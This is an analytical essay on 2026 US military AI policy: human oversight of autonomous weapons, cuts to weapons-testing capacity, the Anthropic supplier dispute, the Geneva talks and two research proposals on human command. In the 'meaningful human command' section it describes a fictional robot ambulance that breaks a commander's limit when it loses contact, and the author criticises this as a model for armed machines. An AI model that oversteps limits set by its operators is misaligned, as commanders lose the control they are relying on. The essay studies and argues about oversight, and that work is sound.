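One sentence in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, orders an update to the directive. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI across the armed forces and intelligence agencies, with fewer "unnecessary barriers". It also calls for systems to be reliable and controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action. The Pentagon must now review the directive every year.

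The memorandum does not mention the senior reviews or the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Pentagon could keep both, define the phrase, or drop the reviews on the grounds that they are a barrier, and in each case claim to be following the order. An annual review could help, since the 2023 directive predates much of the software that armies now use. It also gives officials a regular opportunity to remove requirements that slowed them down the previous year.

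Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis. In a letter to the Pentagon, Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons, and software that recommends targets, from causing friendly fire. He also warned that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into causing an incident. An ally whose citizens or soldiers died in such an incident might restrict American use of its bases or airspace. Manipulation is a less familiar concern than friendly fire, and ordinary testing could easily miss it, because engineers who test for jamming may not think to test for an enemy who wants the weapon to fire.

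### A doctrine in which AI goes first

The Pentagon revised its doctrine for choosing targets two months before the President's order, without announcing the change. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, a chapter on the future describes current practice as a human in the loop who initiates actions. It predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop. It also says the armed forces may need "completely autonomous systems" because of the speed of war and the progress of adversaries.

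The doctrine also warns that the military "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war. An appendix on earlier attempts to automate targeting warns that automation does not replace human thinking. The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but doesn't supply them.

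A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official added that the department's AI technologies do not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

The official's reply and the chapter can both be true, because the reply describes the present and the chapter describes a possible future. The doctrine also doesn't approve any weapon, since Directive 3000.09 governs approval. But the reply goes further than the written policy, because the directive includes a procedure for approving weapons that attack without an operator's intervention. If the official is right, a person currently approves every strike, but the rules don't guarantee this.

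The warning about over-reliance would be more useful if it included practical measures. In the experiments on automation bias, people gave up correct answers when a machine disagreed with them, and telling an officer to be cautious may not help much at the end of a long shift. A minimum time for each check, or a second source for each target, would be easier to enforce.

Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that more AI could prevent mistakes, for example by comparing a target with public maps and flagging anything odd for a person to examine. The school hit during the war with Iran, where an estimated 120 children died, stood beside a naval base. Such warnings are a good idea, but they can only help if the operator has time to examine the target before attacking.

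### The people who check

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone other than the buyer would judge how weapons perform in realistic conditions. Under the directive, the office develops testing standards for autonomous weapons and approves the test plans for major programmes and others it oversees. A small drone or supply robot is rarely a major programme, so the service buying it often runs the tests alone.

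The office has also lost much of its capacity. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut about half its staff. The Pentagon's latest budget request would reduce the office's funding by two-thirds (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The number of autonomous weapons is rising, so these cuts could make it harder to test each one thoroughly.

Each service also has its own weapon-safety boards, such as the Navy's Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board. They examine explosives, fuzes and firing circuits, mainly to find out whether a weapon can go off by accident. Their work is more relevant than Directive 3000.09 to accidents like the one at Fort Polk, where a drone's charge hurt a soldier in a workshop. The boards are less suited to judging whether recognition software can tell a tractor from a tank.

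In a memorandum of September 28, 2026, on systems that shoot down or disable drones, Hegseth told the services not to repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. Legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days once the reviewers have the information they need. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memorandum in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

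Sharing test results between services is reasonable when the equipment and its use are the same. The rules for refusals are more worrying because they give a reviewer with a doubtful test report a reason to approve the request. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force responsible for countering drones. If the official hasn't answered within 30 days, the requester notifies Hegseth's office. The published summaries describe no similar requirement to explain an approval that turns out badly.

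For AI in general, the Pentagon treats a 2021 memo with six principles of "responsible AI" as guidance. GAO, the congressional auditor, asked officials on 10 of the more than 300 AI projects how they applied the memo. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their project's requirements did not match the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. Six had identified risks in using their systems in operations.

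Ten projects are too few to represent 300, some were at an early stage, and identifying a risk may only mean that a team looked for one. The answers about monitoring are harder to excuse, because Directive 3000.09 requires monitoring of the weapons it covers. An official who doesn't know about monitoring either works on something outside the directive or has missed a requirement. The Pentagon's responsible AI division, which could explain the difference, had filled three of its 10 authorised posts by February.

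### What Congress might add

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would put much of the directive into law. Liang reports that the bill keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but would also require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The system would have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

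The committee also wants a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This would cover many of the incidents missed by accident rules based on the cost of the damage. Its usefulness would depend on whether other units could read the entries and whether soldiers could report mistakes without ending their careers.

The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. On October 22, the Center for American Progress was still urging legislators to include strong safeguards in the final bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, so the committee texts are proposals rather than legal requirements.

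Legislation would at least stop a defense secretary from removing the reviews on his own. Tsotniashvili, an expert, told Small Wars Journal that this was necessary but insufficient, because oversight could still be "ceremonial" without ways to hold people accountable. That seems right, since a law could require a supervisor for every armed robot and still allow one exhausted soldier to supervise twenty.

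### Project Agincourt and the case for speed

On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to spread drones and robots through all the services. Owen West, a former Marine and Goldman Sachs trader, is chief executive of Project Agincourt, the team setting up the command. He is on leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces. Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who has led the development of uncrewed systems, is the project's chief operating officer. Both report directly to Hegseth.

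*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of November 30 that sets October 1, 2027 as the date for the command to begin working. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by January 7. A new command of this type needs authorisation from Congress, but if Congress doesn't act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo. The Senate committee's bill would also create a command for robots and autonomous systems.

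The argument for hurrying is serious. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* quotes Hegseth as saying, "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it." Drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine. If American soldiers faced similar attacks, some would die while a useful defence awaited approval.

Whether to wait for a full safety review depends on how soon soldiers need the weapon. Suppose a review takes three months and has a one-in-ten chance of finding a fault that would otherwise kill ten people, so it saves one life on average. If a gun that shoots down drones would save one life a month at a base under regular attack, three people would die during the wait, so the commander should install the gun first. At a base where the gun would save one life every five years, waiting would lose only 0.05 lives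 on average, so the review is well worth the delay.

The figures are invented, but they show why treating delay as a risk makes sense in a war and can mislead in peacetime. The September memorandum applies the same deadlines to American bases at home and forces abroad. A faster review that still finds the fault would be better in either place, which is a good reason to give the test office more people.

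The argument against letting the new command judge its own machines is that its leaders succeed by fielding large numbers of drones and robots soon, while a safety reviewer sometimes has to tell them to wait. The mission statement Vincent quotes is about building capabilities rapidly, sustaining them and winning on cost. Even an honest officer with that mission may interpret an ambiguous test result as a pass.

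Someone whose promotion does not depend on the decision should decide whether a weapon is safe enough. Defenders of the command could reply that outside reviewers suffer no consequences when soldiers go without equipment, and that the people who build a system understand it best. They have a point about expertise, so developers should run most of the tests and explain the failures.

The existing reviews are not fully independent either, because the officials responsible for research and for acquisition each sign one of the approvals. The new command could weaken the reviews further, because Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities". Special Operations Command has some authorities of this kind, and Directive 3000.09 gives it the same duties as a service to test its autonomous weapons and arrange their legal review. If the updated directive did the same for the new command, one headquarters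 could promote a robot, test it and arrange its legal review. Senior approval would still be an outside check on weapons that are not exempt from it.

The task force that pushes counter-drone systems into service also coordinates their safety reviews with the Pentagon's manager for uncrewed systems, according to the official announcement reproduced in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Whoever sets the timetable for these reviews has some influence over how long reviewers can spend on them, even if someone else decides the outcome.

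### Can a supplier say no?

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March, the Pentagon responded with coercive measures that Liang calls unprecedented.

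The company's argument about weapons was partly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the technology was not yet reliable enough for "fully autonomous weapons", and the company insisted that humans make the final decision to use force. This position is stricter than American policy, which allows such weapons after review. A developer may know about failures that a buyer has not seen. Jovana Davidovic, who studies military ethics at the University of Iowa, told Small Wars Journal that the more autonomous a system is, the more its developers' decisions determine what happens.

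In the June memorandum, the government argues that decisions belong to the chain of command, which runs from elected leaders to the soldiers who carry out a mission. The memorandum orders agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that soldiers depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This concern is legitimate, because voters can't remove a company's chief executive and a platoon could be in danger if a supplier switched off its software during an attack.

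The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with waivers of up to a year. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm, takes this to mean companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text is a little narrower, since a contract term that forbids a use is different from a switch that prevents it, but the wording probably leaves enough room for officials who want to treat the two alike.

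Even so, the Pentagon did not immediately stop using Claude. In June, Bloomberg still described Anthropic as a supplier to the Pentagon's classified networks, including for operations against Iran. Officers in Morocco had reportedly used Claude that spring to query Project Maven. Anthropic's legal and contractual position may have changed since.

A supplier's terms provide limited oversight. They cover only that supplier's product, and a robot's recognition software may not contain a language model. The company may be unable to see what happens on a classified network, so it could miss a breach of its terms. The Pentagon can also buy from a competitor with fewer objections. But Anthropic's refusal made public a claim about reliability that the operational test office could examine if it had the staff.

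## What human control means: the Geneva talks and two research proposals

The law of armed conflict already binds soldiers who use drones and armed robots, and it is much harder to change than the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon can rewrite by itself. Governments have argued in Geneva for more than a decade about whether machines that choose their own targets need additional rules. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years drafting rules, but they did not decide whether the result will be binding. One research paper published that year approaches human control through a commander's orders, and another through the training of the soldier beside the machine.

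### Duties that already apply

People who plan or carry out an attack must distinguish between fighters and civilians, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, civilian harm is disproportionate if the attacker should expect it to be excessive compared with the military advantage. The precautions it requires include checking the target, choosing weapons that put fewer civilians at risk, and calling off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is wrong. The protocol also requires states to review whether using each new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances.

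The United States and India have not joined the protocol, but lawyers generally agree that customary law binds every state to the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. Lawyers disagree about whether customary law also requires weapon reviews.

To see how these duties work, suppose a pilot locks an attack drone's software onto an enemy truck 600 metres away, as Ukrainian pilots do for the last part of a flight, and the drone immediately loses its link. It flies on at 20 metres a second and hits the truck 30 seconds later.

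When he locks on, the pilot must have good reason to think the truck is military. If he can't tell from 600 metres, he has to give up the attack or fly closer, where he may lose the link before he can lock on.

Proportionality depends on what the commander could reasonably expect beforehand, so he has to consider people who might arrive during those 30 seconds. To use invented figures, if somebody walks into the blast area every ten minutes on average, the chance of a new arrival before impact is about 5%. On a village street where somebody arrives every 20 seconds on average, the chance is nearly 80%. The same drone could therefore be acceptable on a nearly empty road and unlawful in a village.

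The duty to call off the attack is the hardest to apply. It begins when a mistake becomes apparent, but the pilot can't see a mistake after the link fails. He has probably not broken the law by failing to do something impossible. Armies routinely and lawfully fire artillery shells, which crews can't recall either.

But a shell lands near the place the crew chose, whereas the drone follows the truck. At 40 km/h the truck would travel about 330 metres in 30 seconds, perhaps from open fields into a village, where the drone would strike among people the pilot could not have seen. The decision before the lock therefore matters more. The commander should ask whether an attack that nobody can stop is acceptable in that place, and whether he has another weapon, such as a drone on a fibre-optic cable, that would let the pilot break off the attack.

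Government experts in Geneva agreed in 2023 on measures that would help, including operator training and limits on a weapon's targets, area and duration, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. For this drone, a limit on duration could mean breaking off if it has not reached the truck within a set time.

A weapon review should examine how often the tracking software switches to a different object and what the drone does after losing track of the truck the pilot selected. If the drone starts looking for another truck of the same type, it is selecting its own target, and the pilot's original judgement no longer applies to the attack.

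### When everyone acted reasonably

Suppose the software switches from the truck to a tractor beside it, and the drone kills the farmer. The pilot had locked onto the right vehicle, the commander had relied on a test report showing very few such errors, and the manufacturer had tested the software properly and disclosed the error rate. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases like this, where a machine causes serious harm and nobody seems to deserve the blame.

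Robert Sparrow made a well-known version of the argument in 2007. He argued that if a weapon is autonomous enough, neither its programmer nor the officer who sends it can fairly be held responsible for what it does, and that punishing the machine would be meaningless.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) reject the idea of a gap because a chain of people always decides to build, approve and deploy a weapon. This is true, but identifying who took part does not establish that any of them was at fault.

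The answer depends on what "responsible" means. War crimes generally require intent or at least recklessness, so probably nobody committed one here. Somebody can still have a duty to explain what happened and correct the fault. A state must make reparation when its forces break the law, but if they didn't, the farmer's family may depend on a voluntary payment.

Armies had blameless accidents long before AI, for example when a shell with a hidden defect fell short. Software makes such accidents harder to investigate because more people contribute to them and the machine may destroy the evidence. The excuse that no one was to blame should also get weaker each time the same kind of accident happens. After the first one, the commander and the manufacturer know about the fault, and a commander who keeps using the drone in the same way is no longer acting reasonably. But commanders will only know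 about the fault if someone investigates the first accident and tells other units.

An army could reduce the gap by naming, before an attack, who is responsible for the choice of target, the decision to launch and the condition of the software. It could also promise to compensate civilians without requiring them to prove fault. Neither measure requires finding a culprit, and armies under pressure to find one may choose the most junior person involved.

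### A standard without an agreed meaning

Many governments and campaigners think the answer is "meaningful human control", but they do not agree on what it requires. Hepworth and colleagues report four elements that earlier reviews found in most definitions:

- operators have enough training and information to make sound decisions;
- they can intervene, and have time to do so;
- engineers have tested the weapon and found it predictable and reliable;
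- a system of accountability covers it from design to disposal.

The lost-link drone could satisfy the first, third and fourth elements, but it fails the second for 30 seconds. Someone who requires a chance to intervene throughout the attack would say that the pilot lacks meaningful control, while someone who looks at the whole attack might say that he exercised it by choosing the truck. A treaty that used the phrase "meaningful control" without defining it would let each army choose the reading it preferred.

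The expert group in Geneva now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Its members were still debating the phrase's meaning in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). Reaching Critical Will also reported that early in 2026 some participants complained that the draft no longer included language on predictability, traceability and reliability. This omission may matter more than the choice of phrase, because a reviewer can test whether a weapon is predictable.

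The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, still uses the older phrase. The phrase appears in the title of the committee's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement from the week of the conference.

### What the conference decided

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty with 128 member states and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. The treaty's Seventh Review Conference lasted five days and ended in the early hours of November 21, 2026.

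The conference gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The group can also recommend the instrument's legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol, Anews reports. The conference failed to agree on the word "negotiate", although ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) describes the outcome as an agreement to open formal negotiations.

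The change is easier to judge beside the group's earlier instructions, which UN (2022) and UN (2025) documents record.

| Decision | What the experts had to do |
|---|---|
| 2021 | "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
| 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The word "elaborate" was already there in 2021, but what the experts are supposed to produce has changed from possible measures to parts of an instrument, and now to the instrument itself. This is real progress, though small for five years of work, and an instrument could still turn out to be a list of voluntary good practices.

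*Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a UN General Assembly resolution from the 2025 session, asked the experts to complete their work "with a view to future negotiations". They adopted their final report by consensus on September 4, according to a UN transcript.

Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating binding rules, and around 100 countries supported having such rules fairly soon, according to a Reuters report relayed by Khaama Press. By August, the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states willing to negotiate from the experts' draft, up from 42 a year earlier.

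Russia and the United States planned to oppose the talks before they began, according to Hindustan Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). AFP reported in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that a majority favoured a binding agreement, but countries with the technology, including these two, were reluctant. ABC Color and Khaama Press also list Israel among the opponents.

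*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the last night. At about 2 a.m., the text before delegates would have had them "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 both were gone. Løvold's newsletter favours a treaty, and the meeting was closed, so some of his account must come from delegates in the corridors. He blames both countries in his headline, but in his telling the United States helped weaken the text earlier in the week and the final objections came from Russia.

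The Trump administration said in March 2026 that American policy did not prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons, according to *Rules about LAWS*, an opinion article in the Hindustan Times. This position is consistent with Directive 3000.09.

India's position at the conference is less clear. It chaired the first meeting of the expert group in 2017, but voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. Days after the Geneva conference, its ambassador called at the UN Security Council for human oversight of military AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Calls for Human Oversight in AI Use During Armed Conflicts* (2026). The speech does not show how India would vote on binding rules, because a government can want human oversight and still oppose a treaty that requires it.

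The Red Cross regretted that the conference had missed an opportunity. It wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrictions on the rest. In August it had published a working paper listing the "critical elements" of such an instrument (ICRC, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible.

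Nakamitsu is right that it is open, but Russia or the United States can close it again in 2028. Treaty supporters could instead negotiate outside the convention. In October 2026, 163 states backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. Governments did something similar in 1997, when they negotiated a ban on anti-personnel mines outside the convention, but Russia, the United States and India never joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way might have stricter terms but leave out several of the armies most likely to use these weapons.

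### Machines the rules would not touch

The experts' December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text*, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The description was provisional, but it gives a good idea of what a future rule might cover.

| Machine | Covered by the draft description? |
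|---|---|
| Robotic mule carrying supplies | No, it has no weapon |
| Attack drone that a pilot steers to the target | No |
| Ground robot whose gun a soldier aims and fires | No |
| Software that ranks targets for an officer to approve | Probably not |
| Drone that locks onto a target its pilot chose | Probably not, even after the link fails |
| Patriot air-defence system in automatic mode | Probably, although it did not use machine learning |
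| Munition that searches an area and attacks what it recognises | Yes |

A rule based on this description would therefore not cover most of the robots now working in Ukraine. It would also miss many of the dangers they pose to nearby soldiers, such as a charge that explodes in a workshop. These gaps are no reason to reject the rule, because a treaty on autonomous weapons need not replace ordinary weapon safety. But governments should not present it as a solution to the problems of military AI in general.

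The omission of targeting software is more worrying. An officer who approves an alert after three seconds has intervened, so the system stays outside the draft's description even if he has approved every alert that day. The draft improves on the American directive in one respect, because it covers combinations of components. It could apply to a scouting robot, a network and a mortar together if they attacked without human intervention, even though the robot carries no weapon.

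### Orders for when nobody can answer

Hepworth and colleagues think the debate about control starts from the wrong model. Armies already use "mission command", in which a commander explains a mission's purpose, the result he wants and the limits, then leaves the method to his subordinates. The researchers propose treating autonomous machines in a similar way, which they call "meaningful human command".

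Kate Devitt had introduced the term in 2023 with a more specific proposal, "advance control directives". She borrowed the idea from medicine, where patients can record which treatments they would accept if they became unable to speak. A commander would specify in advance what a machine may do in a range of situations. Hepworth and colleagues draw more on mission command, so in their proposal the commander gives the machine a purpose to interpret as well as a list of permitted actions.

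An officer who approves each attack looks at the particular target before he decides. If he instead writes a directive in advance, it still works when the link fails, and he could direct more machines because he doesn't have to attend to each attack. But he has to decide without seeing the target, and the directive can't cover situations he didn't foresee.

The paper's main example is a fictional robot ambulance carrying an unconscious soldier. The robot offers three routes, and the commander picks one that is partly hidden by trees. He orders it to put concealment before speed and to notify him, with a recommendation, if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey. When the track turns out to be dusty, the robot slows down and tells him. Slowing down adds only 2 to 3% to the journey.

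Then a fallen tree blocks the track. The detour would add 7%, so the robot sends a message, but the message fails. The robot takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves once he hears about it.

The researchers regard this as a success, and for an ambulance it probably is, since waiting could kill the patient. But the robot relaxed a limit because it could not reach the person who set that limit. An armed robot that reasoned the same way could decide that its purpose justified attacking outside its permitted area. An armed machine should normally be allowed to do less when it loses contact. The example would be more reassuring if the commander had said beforehand that the robot could take a longer detour if it lost contact.

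The arguments for the proposal are stronger than the evidence for it. A weapon that needs constant supervision gives the enemy an obvious communications link to jam. Waiting for approval can waste the speed that made the machine useful. Armies also know how to hold commanders responsible for orders, but they are less familiar with the role of a supervisor watching a screen.

No experiment in the paper shows that a robot can understand a commander's purpose. In 2020, Robert Bunker answered "yes and no" to whether machines could work with a commander's intent, follow mission orders and show disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change all three answers to "yes", based partly on a robot they invented. They also cite a study of preferences rather than robot capabilities, in which American military cadets were more willing to serve in teams where people directed the machines than in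 teams where machines directed the people.

### Soldiers as handlers

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, compares a soldier who works with a machine to the handler of a military dog. A well-trained, reliable dog can still do something unexpected, and nobody can look inside its head to find out why. Handlers manage this by getting to know the animal.

Wood wants the future handler to be present while engineers train the AI. The handler would learn what data they used, see which mistakes the system makes and try to trick it into making more. In the field, he would decide whether using the system was safe and lawful, and would halt a strike if it was not, even if an officer had ordered the mission. Afterwards he would help technicians find faults and have some say in retraining.

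This is also Wood's answer to opaque AI, systems whose reasoning people can't follow. Engineers have tried to build explanations into such systems, but an explanation can be wrong or make an operator overconfident. Wood argues that trust depends more on familiarity. A tank commander may sense that something is wrong with his vehicle before he can say what it is. Similarly, a handler who had seen the software confuse tractors with trucks in low sun would be careful at dusk, without knowing how the software works.

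Wood also thinks handlers would help close the responsibility gap, because a dog's handler answers for its mistakes. Blaming the handler seems fair when he knew about a weakness and ignored it, but it is much less fair when the fault was new, or when the army gave him two days of training and an order to launch. His responsibility should depend on whether he had the time and authority to do the job Wood describes.

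The comparison with dogs fails in several ways, some of which Wood discusses. One error can spread across many networked weapons, whereas a frightened dog affects only its handler. Machines are also prone to problems that dogs don't have, such as bad training data and deliberate electronic interference. Soldiers' attachment to machines can be dangerous too. One American bomb-disposal soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. Wood suggests moving the same AI program between replaceable machines, so that soldiers would keep a familiar partner when a machine is lost.

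Software updates are a bigger problem than Wood allows. A dog changes little from one day to the next, but an update can change how a drone responds while its controls look the same. The handler's instincts would then be based on the old version. Britain's targeting network changes every eight to twelve weeks. If getting to know each version took two weeks, a handler would spend between a sixth and a quarter of the time between updates learning the current version.

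Identical copies have an advantage as well as the risk Wood describes. If one handler finds a way to fool the software, he can warn everyone who uses the same version, which a dog handler can't do so easily. But an attack drone is destroyed on its first successful mission, so its pilot can become familiar only with the model and the software. He also can't watch it for signs of trouble as a handler watches a dog, especially if it finishes its attack within seconds or he is directing six other drones.

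Wood argues for his proposal and sketches how it would work, but acknowledges that researchers still need to study how real teams perform. His reliance on "gut feelings" needs testing most. In earlier experiments on automation bias, people with a little knowledge of AI trusted it more than people with none. Practice with a system's mistakes might prevent that, or it might make soldiers more confident. An army could test this by giving trained handlers and ordinary operators the same mixture of correct and false targets.

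### The same drone under both proposals

A directive could improve the attack on the truck. Before launch, the commander might order the drone to continue without a link only for a set number of seconds, and only while the truck stayed on a certain stretch of road. If either condition failed, the drone would have to break off and fly somewhere safe. The commander would then have decided what the drone does in the 30 seconds that nobody can supervise, instead of leaving it to the manufacturer's default setting.

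The drone has to be able to measure the conditions reliably. It can count seconds, and it can estimate its position, though jamming may make that difficult. An order to break off if a civilian appears depends on recognition software that may miss a child beside the truck. A commander who relied on that order could approve a more dangerous attack than he would have without it.

A handler's knowledge helps mostly before the pilot locks on to a target. A pilot who has tried to fool the tracker may know that it jumps between vehicles when they pass close together, and would therefore wait until the tractor had gone. He could also tell the commander how many seconds the tracker usually stays on target, which would make the directive more realistic. If the software changed the night before, he should test it again or refuse to lock on near other vehicles.

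The two proposals therefore work better together. The commander would answer for the limits, and the pilot for deciding to launch within them. If the tracker still switched to the tractor for a reason nobody had seen before, neither proposal would make anyone guilty, but investigators would know what the commander and pilot had each been told and had decided.

Neither proposal lets anyone call off the attack after the link to the drone fails. In a village, the commander may have to use a drone that abandons its attack as soon as it loses contact, even though more enemy trucks would escape.
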